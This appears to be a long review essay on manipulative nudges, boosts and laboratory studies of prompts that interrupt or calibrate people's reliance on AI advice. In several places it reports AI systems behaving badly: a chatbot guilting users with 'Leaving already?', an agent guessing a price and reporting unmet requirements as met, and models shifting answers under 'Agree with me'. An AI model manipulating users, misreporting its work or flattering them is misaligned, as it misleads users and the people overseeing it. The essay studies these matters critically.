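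In his 2022 account, Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent: they choose a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they influence. This fits the way companies often design software. Suppose a team tests twenty wordings of an upgrade offer and keeps the one that sells most. Nobody on the team lied or wanted customers to feel foolish, so Noggle's 1996 definition may not apply. Klenk's account still counts this as manipulation because the team never asked whether the winning text informed customers or embarrassed them.

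People dress up for job interviews without asking whether a suit gives the employer any reason to hire them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against the view that all non-rational influence is manipulative, and it suggests that Klenk's account may be too demanding as well. One possible answer is that employers expect the suit and discount it, while customers can't do the same with wording that a company chose by experiment.

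Other philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced by a doctor's advice but takes the drug because refusing would upset the doctor. The patient could say no, but it would be awkward, and a measure of effort that only counts clicks would miss that awkwardness.

None of these definitions makes manipulation always wrong. Most philosophers allow that a strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong, or that manipulation is not wrong at all in some settings, such as games. If a bank exaggerated a danger to stop a customer from sending her savings to a fraudster, it might manipulate her and still act rightly. An accurate warning would be better, if it worked.

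### Prompts that adapt to each person

These definitions are easiest to apply to a prompt that stays the same long enough for people to inspect it. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, examines nudges that keep changing. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps responds to the individual driver. If she ignores a suggested turn, it works out a new route from her position and the traffic. Yeung calls such data-driven nudges hypernudges. They adapt to the person's behaviour and to trends across all users, and they send data back to the company for other uses. A hypernudging version of the yearly-plan offer might use past behaviour to target one customer late at night and another after a price comparison, when each tends to give in.

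The usual defence of a nudge is that people can see it and refuse it. With a hypernudge, each customer sees only their own version and can't easily find out why they got it, because the company usually keeps its model secret. Yeung argues that consent doesn't solve this problem. By one estimate she cites, reading every relevant privacy policy would take a person 244 hours a year, and companies often collect data before they know how they will use it. She also distinguishes consenting to data processing from consenting to be deceived.

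Telling people about a nudge might make it less manipulative. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that the healthier food is displayed most prominently so that customers will choose it. She thinks the sign could remove the manipulation but would probably weaken the nudge, and she quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark". *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments that mostly found no such weakening, though in several of them at least half the participants hadn't understood the disclosure.

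The best reply to Yeung is that adaptation alone is not enough to condemn a prompt, as her own example of Google Maps suggests. Few drivers feel manipulated by it, because it adapts to reach a destination they entered. The danger comes when a prompt adapts to serve a goal the company chose, such as selling more yearly subscriptions, and this commercial self-interest is Yeung's main worry. She also calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but she supports this by explaining how they work, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

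### Boosts

Some interventions make people better at choosing instead of steering their choices. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call an intervention a boost if it builds a competence, such as understanding statistics. In one study they describe, a short computer course taught people to turn probabilities into counts ("3 in 200" for "1.5 percent"), and the skill showed no decline after 15 weeks. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so nobody can administer one in secret. People keep the skill, so they can also use it when a company has designed a choice for its own benefit. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosts respect people's autonomy more than nudges do, though they don't rank boosts above nudges in general and think the two can complement each other.

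Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges from boosts by removing the intervention and seeing what people do. If their behaviour goes back to what it was, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. Any company could test its prompts this way, for example by switching off a warning about rude comments for a month and checking whether people who used to get it write more politely than people who never did. The distinction blurs for warnings and reminders, which Sunstein calls educative nudges. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that these largely overlap with boosts that help only in a single situation.

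Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, doubts that boosts are morally superior to nudges. He discusses an infographic showing what happens to 200 women with and without breast cancer screening. Four die of the disease without screening and three with it, but three others are treated unnecessarily if screened. The British health service declined to publish the infographic, and Bovens suspects that officials feared it would discourage women from being screened. Across the country, screening saves about 1,300 lives a year and leads to about 4,000 unnecessary treatments. If clearer information meant that fewer women were screened and more died, he thinks a health service might reasonably "boost a bit less". Advocates of boosts can answer that the decision belongs to the women, which Bovens concedes.

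Bovens's other argument bears more directly on prompts. Supporters of boosting count it as a boost when someone installs an app that interrupts her own mindless scrolling. Bovens asks why it should matter whether she sets up the nudge herself or authorises someone else to, such as a spouse who plans the meals or an elected government whose nudges are transparent and easy to resist. If he is right, two identical prompts can differ morally because the user asked for only one of them. *Nudge Versus Boost* (2018) likewise argues that whether a policy is a nudge or a boost can't settle whether it is permissible.

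### Five tests

Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can pick out the feature that provoked the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. For prompts, the theories supply most of the questions:

- Is the purpose visible? Users should be able to guess roughly why the prompt appeared, and the real reason shouldn't shock them.
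- Would the user endorse it? Thaler and Sunstein ask whether people end up better off by their own judgment. Bovens's argument suggests also asking about the prompt itself: would the user, on a calm day and knowing how it works, leave it switched on?
- Is refusal as easy as acceptance? The costs include guilt and awkwardness as well as clicks.
- Does the question also go to people who chose the other way? This comes from the arithmetic of switching more than from the philosophers, but it gives outsiders a way to look for the carelessness that worries Klenk. A designer who wanted people to see their reasons would usually expect to find mistakes on both sides.
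- Who gains? A benefit to the company doesn't prove manipulation, but it is a reason to check the other answers more closely.

| Test | Rude message | Yearly plan | "Leaving already?" | Agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose visible? | Yes | Yes, unless the seller targets it secretly | Partly | Partly |
| User would endorse it? | Often, once calm | If likely to stay ten months | Doubtful | For risky actions |
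| Refusal as easy? | Yes | Yes, but switching is hard to undo | Easy to do, may feel unkind | One click, but the work may stop |
| Asked the other way? | No | No | No | No |
| Who gains? | The recipient, often the writer | The seller, and customers who stay | The company, perhaps the user | The user and the company |

All four prompts go only one way, so that test alone can't separate them. The distinction depends on whether the user would want a one-way prompt, as most people would for a warning about payments to strangers.

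The warning about a rude message is the easiest to defend. It hides nothing and invites the reflection that Sunstein asks for. Noggle would object only if the company tried to mislead, for instance by telling writers that most people regret such comments when it had no reason to think so. Yet the warning doesn't fit Thaler and Sunstein's justification very well, because it may help the recipient most, and a writer who meant to wound is no better off by his own judgment. The case for stopping him rests on the harm to someone else, which is not a paternalistic reason. That case is weaker when the app is wrong, for example if it flags a joke between friends.

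Whether the yearly plan's offer is manipulative depends on facts that customers can't see. With 20 percent off, a year costs as much as 9.6 monthly payments, so anyone who would have cancelled within nine months loses money by switching. Susser and colleagues would probably find nothing hidden, since everybody knows shops want to sell. On Noggle's account, the same box is manipulative if the seller expects this customer to leave in the spring and advertises the discount to keep her from thinking about that. Klenk would condemn it if the seller chose the wording by sales figures alone, and Yeung would want to know whether a model had picked out customers who forget to cancel. Adding "cheaper if you stay at least ten months" would address much of this criticism, because it gives customers the fact they need.

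The accounts disagree most about "Leaving already?" It is close to Uber's question to its drivers, which Susser and colleagues judged not to be manipulative. But the drivers knew that Uber made money from their rides. Someone who hears "Leaving already?" from a friend assumes the friend will miss her, and if the company added the line to lengthen sessions, that assumption hides the company's purpose. Susser and colleagues could therefore judge the line either way, depending on what the user understands. For Noggle, guilt towards a program with no feelings to hurt doesn't fit the situation, so a company that set out to cause it is manipulating the user. A language model might also produce the line because people talk that way, without anyone at the company planning it. On Klenk's account, this is still manipulation if the company saw that the line kept people talking and never asked why.

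It is unclear whether the chatbot meets Thaler and Sunstein's conditions, because closing the app is easy unless guilt counts as a burden. The question about people who chose the other way is more useful. A chatbot that asked "Leaving already?" after five minutes and "Shouldn't you get some sleep?" after three hours would seem much more like a friend.

On most of the accounts, the agent's request would not be manipulative, since it openly asks for a decision and needn't push towards either answer. It may still fail to support the user. Someone who can't understand the command has nothing to reflect on, so the request might even count as manipulative by Sunstein's wording, though that seems the wrong word. Yeung's criticism of privacy notices fits better, because people click "Allow" the way they click "I accept", and the company gets a record of consent that is little evidence of what they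 understood. A short explanation of what the command could destroy would help, and would come closer to a boost if users learned from it to recognise dangerous commands themselves.

Companies can change their systems as well as teach users. Bovens cites the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that business leaders and politicians like to push responsibility onto individuals because this spares them from making larger changes. A company that can keep its agent away from important files has less need to ask the user whether each command is safe.

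## Laboratory experiments on prompts that interrupt reliance on AI advice

People often follow an AI's advice even when it is wrong and they would have chosen better alone. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as giving their own answer first. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", or have to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Laboratory experiments are well suited to studying these steps because researchers can mix bad advice with good and count how often people catch it.

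### Thinking before seeing the answer

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 75 percent of the meals. For the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little.

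The researchers built three cognitive forcing designs:

- On demand: the AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: the message "AI is processing the image" stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

In two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A sixth condition had no AI. Each participant tried two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each, and the advice was wrong on three of the twelve.

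When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs picked its wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time. With the forcing designs, this overreliance fell to 48 percent, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 percent. But people with no AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with the ordinary designs. Getting both choices right was harder, and people did so 3 percent of the time with the ordinary designs, 9 percent with the forcing designs and 18 percent with no AI.

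The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The result for the 30-second wait is a little surprising, since Isler and Yilmaz found that forced pauses of 10 or 20 seconds didn't help people solve puzzles. Perhaps waiting for advice is different because people use the time to form a guess that they can compare with the advice. The experiment may also have been too small to detect differences between the designs.

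### Rejecting bad advice or rejecting all advice

Across all the meals, the forcing designs made no difference to accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with them and 56 percent without. The published averages imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy when the AI's advice was good, from about 72 percent with the ordinary designs to about 67 percent. In 100 meals, then, the forcing designs gained about five right answers on the 25 with bad advice and lost about four on the 75 with good advice.

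These are rough estimates, but they suggest a problem that grows as AI improves. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and people reacted at the same rates, the forcing designs would gain about one right answer in 100 and lose nearly five. People might doubt a more accurate AI less, but the more often it is right, the more selective their doubts have to be. To show that a design works, researchers therefore need to measure underreliance, which means rejecting an AI's advice when it is right, as well as overreliance.

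Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) measured both in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*. Their system critiques the user's reasoning instead of asking the user to critique the AI's. Participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price, ticked the features that supported their prediction and rated their confidence. If someone predicted a high price because of the living area, the system might ask how also considering the kitchen would change her confidence. It then showed her how that would change the AI model's confidence in her prediction, and compared both changes with past sales. Next, it questioned features that the model rated as unreliable, and suggested a different price category if the evidence supported one. Participants could revise their answers along the way, but never saw the model's own prediction.

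A second group saw the model's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. A third saw evidence for and against each price category but no prediction, and a fourth had no AI. Compared with traditional AI support, the critiques reduced overreliance, but they could also increase underreliance and mental demand. Tian and colleagues do not list higher accuracy among their main findings. The model was right on 87 percent of the houses held back to test it, so people had about seven times as many chances to go wrong by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice. Some of the fall in overreliance may also have come from hiding the prediction, since people can't copy an answer they haven't seen.

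In both experiments, the designs seemed to work best for people who already had the means to check the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among those who scored high, and from 3 to 6 percent among those who scored low, an increase that could be due to chance. In the house-price experiment, the critiques reduced overreliance mainly among people who knew the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had more education.

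### Questions about an AI's plan

Many newer AI systems first show a plan of the steps they will take, so the user has to judge whether a method makes sense rather than accept or reject a single answer, such as a recommended ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and the resulting draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app. The researchers had planted a flaw in three of the plans: one had a wrong step, one was missing a step, and one had several irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any flaws.

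One group answered a question about assumptions by selecting a step of the plan and choosing or writing the assumption that the AI seemed to have made there. A second group answered a what-if question by picking the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, which the researchers checked against the planted flaws.

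The assumptions group missed the fewest flaws and the what-if group the most. The difference between them was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group also rejected sound drafts least often, so there was no sign that the question made people more suspicious of drafts in general, though the differences in that rate could be due to chance.

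Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions is better than asking about hypothetical changes. But the two prompts were also written differently. A language model prepared the assumptions questions for each step of each plan, with possible answers to choose from, while the what-if questions came from a template. The assumptions prompt may have worked better because it pointed to something specific in the plan.

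A larger problem is that the study's adjusted results may be reversed. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group did worst, with odds of giving accurate feedback only 0.45 times those of the group with no prompt. In the same adjusted model, people were more accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, which contradicts the raw figures, and open-minded thinkers scored lower. Counting inaccurate answers as accurate would produce this pattern. If that happened, the assumptions question did much better than no prompt, but if it didn't, even its advantage over the what-if question is in doubt.

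### A chatbot that answers with questions

A chatbot can withhold its answer and ask people to reflect, rather than question them about an answer it has given. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research and advisory organisation, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US and described the trial in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants faced scenarios in which people often make mistakes. In one, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the library offered a better room for free. Half of them had already paid a non-refundable $300, and the other half $30. The money was gone either way, so the amount shouldn't have affected their choice.

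BIT randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first had no AI, and the second could choose to open a chatbot called Pip. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to message Pip, but this version had instructions to ask questions such as "What would a successful outcome look like?" and not to give answers. The table leaves out the second group. Its first four rows show how far an irrelevant or misleading detail moved people's choices, so smaller numbers are better in those rows.

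| Scenario | No AI | Pip gives answers | Pip asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: more people keep the hotel room after paying $300 | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: more people abandon the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: a random number shifts the median estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy: fewer people choose the cheap subscription once a pointless third option appears | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |
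| Moral dilemma: fewer people approve of pushing a man to save five than of switching a train | 71 points | 67 points | 56 points |

The version of Pip that gave answers reduced the first three biases but tripled the decoy effect. BIT tried it out to see why. When the pointless option was present, Pip could explain that it pushed people towards the expensive subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the logical choice. Newer models may not make this mistake, but it shows that an AI may pass on a bias even when it can identify it.

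The version of Pip that asked questions had a statistically significant effect only on the moral dilemma, where people judged the two cases more alike. BIT calls these judgments more consistent, but they aren't clearly more accurate, because many philosophers think pushing someone to his death is worse than diverting a train. The weak results elsewhere fit what happened with the bat-and-ball puzzle, where many people couldn't correct themselves because they lacked a method. Someone who has never heard of sunk costs is unlikely to work out the principle when a chatbot asks what matters most to her.

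BIT then took Pip away and gave everyone two new scenarios, about gym classes and a cinema ticket. The earlier conversations made no significant difference. Neither version of Pip was a boost by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, which is whether a change in behaviour outlasts the intervention.

In the group without AI, 94 percent of people finished the experiment, compared with 70 percent of those who had to consult the answering Pip and 65 percent of those who had to consult the questioning one. Those who stayed differed from those who left, for example in age and income. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could substantially shrink or even reverse some of the effects.

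### Slowing down a chatbot

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six kinds of friction. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words: one with each kind of friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After each text, participants rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Texts written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.0 out of 5.

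| Design | What it did | Rise in ownership rating |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply was visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| User Echo | Users had to draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
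| Hold Reveal | The reply was readable only while users held down four keys | 1.00 |

All six designs raised ownership, but writing without AI raised it most, by 2.71. All six also increased workload. Each took longer on average than writing without AI, so the added friction cancelled any time the AI saved, at least for a paragraph of this length. Think Multiplier added 3.4 minutes to a task that took 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot.

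The designs improved memory less consistently. Later in the session, participants tried to reproduce what they had written, and the researchers scored their attempts from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.38 for texts written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for those written alone. Five of the designs improved recall, with Elenchus improving it the most (by 0.40), while User Echo made no significant difference. When participants picked out their own sentence from four options, only Elenchus and Less is More helped significantly.

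The result for User Echo is relevant to the "update" design in the meal experiment because in both, the user answers first and then sees the AI's contribution. Chen and Gero suggest that people who had contributed an idea could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose without reading it closely. With Elenchus and Less is More, they had to put the text together themselves. But the experiment didn't include planted errors, so it didn't test whether people who remember more of a text are also better at spotting its mistakes.

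*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, came closer to testing that. In it, 398 people wrote an essay on the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. Then, without AI help, they judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages contained an error. One group wrote the essay alone, another had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had a chatbot that would only coach them until their draft contained a position and an argument for it. After that, it would also write text if asked.

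People in the third group spent 4.8 minutes longer on the essay than those with the ordinary chatbot, and 4.8 minutes less on judging the passages. They were no more accurate overall, as all the groups judged between 62 and 66 percent of the passages correctly. When they detected an error, they identified its type correctly 90 percent of the time, against 78 percent with the ordinary chatbot. They both detected the error and identified its type in 44 percent of all flawed passages, against 38 percent with the ordinary chatbot, but this difference could be due to chance. The early effort seems to have made people faster at judging AI text, but not clearly better at it or more sceptical.

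A fourth group tested whether delay alone would do the same. Each member got access to the chatbot's writing function after the same delay as a matched person in the third group, regardless of what the member had drafted. Of the 60 people who got access before they finished, 16 still had an empty draft. The fourth group took 2.9 minutes longer than the third to judge the passages, which suggests that having a position first matters more than waiting. Two problems weaken this evidence, though. Su and colleagues recruited the fourth group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and a faulty timer kept the writing function from 14 of its 94 members.

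### An alert or a recommendation

The designs so far interrupt people whether or not there is an error to catch. An AI can instead intervene only at critical decisions, either by flagging them or by recommending what to do. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* summarises an experiment that compared these options in chess, where computers play far better than people and can measure the quality of every move. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 players with official master titles, played full games. In some games, the AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

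Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Alerts improved both the immediate move and the moves that followed. Recommendations improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over those later moves. One player said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect and think the recommendations disrupted the players' own train of thought. A simpler cause may also contribute, since a computer's best move can lead to a position that the player never planned for and doesn't understand.

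For expert players, an alert brought more than 70 percent of the benefit of a recommendation, while weaker players gained less from alerts. An alert signals when to think, so it helps only players who can find a good move once they try.

These alerts worked under nearly ideal conditions. They came only at moments that mattered, so players had good reason to take them seriously. In hospitals, by contrast, alerts are common and many are false alarms. The experiment's AI was also almost never wrong, so the results can't show whether people would resist a bad recommendation.

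### How users rate these designs

The average ratings in the meal experiment only weakly support the finding researchers often cite it for, that people dislike the designs that work best. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with the forcing designs and 3.91 with the ordinary ones, and their wish to use the system at 3.62 and 3.78. Both differences could be due to chance, but people did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

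The finding rests mainly on a correlation. The more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. That could mean that people dislike effective designs, but it could also be because people who trust an AI more follow it more often, whatever the design. People who enjoy effortful thinking showed the clearest dislike, rating the forcing designs significantly lower for both trust and preference, although they benefited most from them.

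Other experiments show that ratings are a poor guide to how well a design works. Ghosh and colleagues found that people rated both questions together as more helpful than either question alone, but the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. Su and colleagues found that people who had to earn the chatbot's help reported more effort than those with an ordinary chatbot, but not significantly more frustration.

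Effort that didn't seem to serve the task annoyed people most. One of Chen and Gero's participants complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, but the chatbot kept asking questions. Several wanted to be able to turn such questioning on for studying or developing ideas and off for other work. To reach the 20-word minimum, one participant padded prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

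### What laboratory participants don't face

Nearly all these participants worked for pay, and their mistakes had little or no consequence for them. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. They also excluded 49 of the 260 people they had recruited, because these people kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment, but a company can't exclude customers who click without looking, and those customers may be the ones who most need a prompt. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but high-stakes work might also come with deadlines and a manager who expects the AI to save time.

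The planted errors were also unusually common. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and three of the five plans and half of the passages contained flaws. People who often encounter errors have a reason to keep looking for them, but if nearly all the commands that an AI agent proposes are harmless, checking them will rarely seem worth the trouble.

All of these experiments with AI advice also measured people only briefly, in most cases in a single session of an hour or less. A participant in the meal experiment saw each forcing design 13 times, including practice, and the people who reviewed plans answered their questions for only five tasks. An office worker could see that many prompts in a morning. Habituation can set in within a few exposures, and if people start padding their prompts with repeated letters in the first hour, they will probably find more effective workarounds within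 a month.

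## Laboratory experiments on reassuring notices and expressed confidence

Some designs change how much people trust what they read without slowing them down. A "high confidence" label beside an AI's answer gives users less reason to check it, while "I'm not sure, but..." gives them more. Either message helps only if it matches how likely the answer is to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, so the match is often poor.

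### Stated confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, saw an AI's suggestion with a note that its confidence was high, moderate or low, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles the note fitted the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the AI had high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and on the other five its confidence was moderate.

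The share of right answers rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the notes were accurate, but by only 2 points when they were misleading. Fregosi and colleagues also measured how people who had solved a puzzle responded to wrong advice. The ratio of right answers given up to right answers kept was 0.46 when the AI expressed high confidence and 0.14 when it expressed low confidence. Low confidence also did harm when the advice was right, because people who had started with a wrong answer mostly stuck to it.

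Participants' ratings depended more on the tone of the advice than on its quality. On a four-point usefulness scale, high-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Whether the confidence was deserved made a much smaller difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that adjusted its notes to please users would therefore end up expressing more confidence, whether or not the AI had become more accurate.

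Everyone got the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so differences between the puzzles could explain some of these results.

### Expressed doubt

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it expressed doubt in the first person. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Most also saw answers from an AI, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems...". This group agreed with the AI 75 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for those who saw plain answers, and answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 64 percent. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's unclear, but...", had smaller effects that could be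 due to chance.

People with no AI scored 74 percent, so the expressions of doubt did little more than undo the harm of consulting an AI that was wrong half the time. Because they appeared at random, they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, and probably helped by making people check. With an AI that is nearly always right, random doubt would mostly waste people's time. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the AI, though they didn't rate the AI as significantly less trustworthy.

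Villavicencio and colleagues then tested whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people similar questions, again with an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw a bar showing the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a percentage for each step, and a third saw the most uncertain words shaded in red.

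| Measure | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Final answer right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI, but two of them changed behaviour in ways that a survey of trust alone would not have detected. Shading single words raised agreement with wrong answers (from 52 to 57 percent) about as much as with right ones (from 83 to 89 percent), perhaps because the unshaded words looked verified by contrast. People who saw the reasoning steps checked less. They clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent without a display, and ran fewer web searches. One of them saw no need to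 check because "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

### Check marks on an agent's work

An AI agent's mistake may be hidden in any of its many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people look for such mistakes. Their agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and lists its actions beside screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

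In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent guessed a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

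The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited its evidence, and a checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. People caught 39 percent of wrong results with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the checklist, though each summary was used with different tasks. Those who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Some were reassured just by seeing evidence on the screen, even though it didn't support the result.

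For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full list of actions. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking an item led to the relevant action or screenshot. The researchers assigned the marks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green one. Each participant judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong.

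| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, all judgments (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display, so they caught no more errors with the new one. They did catch the other 13 faster with it.

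The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people felt surer after accepting a right result than after accepting a wrong one, so their doubts were a useful signal to look again. That difference disappeared with the new display. One participant disliked the all-or-nothing marks, saying "it's 100% confident [with] the check mark".

This is thin evidence about reassuring notices. With 12 participants, the plausible range for the overall change in confidence runs from a large fall to a very large rise, and the range for the change in confidence in accepted errors starts near zero. The check marks also came with highlights, links and a list of assumptions, any of which could have made people more confident. But participants could use the browser to redo the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. False confidence could do more harm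 in everyday use, because it would affect whether people check at all.

### Disclaimers

Chatbots commonly display a disclaimer that they can make mistakes. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short texts about finance, health and AI. The disclaimer appeared in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Its placement made no significant difference to how much people thought it had influenced them. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 3.40 for the bold disclaimer and 3.12 for texts without one. These ratings are a poor measure of real influence, because people reported being influenced by a disclaimer even when the text had none.

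Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one felt more confident in the information because of it. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. The idea is plausible, but the claim in the paper's subtitle that disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions" goes well beyond the data, because nobody in the study had to make a decision or spot a false claim. Villavicencio and colleagues cite other work in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

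### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California are among the states asking companies to remind users that chatbots aren't real people (WUWM, 2026). The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that this will protect users much. In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people who seek out a chatbot for conversation already know what it is, so a reminder may not reduce their risk. If they are isolated, it could add to their distress.

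This is an argument rather than an experimental result. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence on chatbots and how best to word the reminders. Investigators could show reminders to a random half of a chatbot's users and track loneliness and distress in both halves for several months.

In an experiment described in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), participants revealed more about themselves and felt more supported when they believed that a chatbot was a person. Telling them that it was a chatbot might make them more guarded, which could protect their privacy but also make the conversation less comforting. However, the experiment changed what people believed, whereas a reminder usually repeats what they already know.

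### When the user asks "Are you sure?"

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer may also type "Are you sure?" and treat the reply as a second opinion.

Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, tested whether follow-up messages change language models' answers to 100 personal questions about ending a relationship, quitting a job, having children, moving and investing. Five models picked an answer on a scale from "yes" to "no", with "need more information" in the middle, then received one of seven follow-up messages and answered again. "Are you sure?", "So what should I do?" and "Give me a clear decision" moved answers towards "no" more often than towards "yes". Claude 3.5 Haiku moved towards "no" in about 40 percent of cases, while o4-mini, an OpenAI model, mostly kept its answers. "I don't want to do it. Agree with me" had a stronger effect,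 moving some models towards "no" more than 70 percent of the time.

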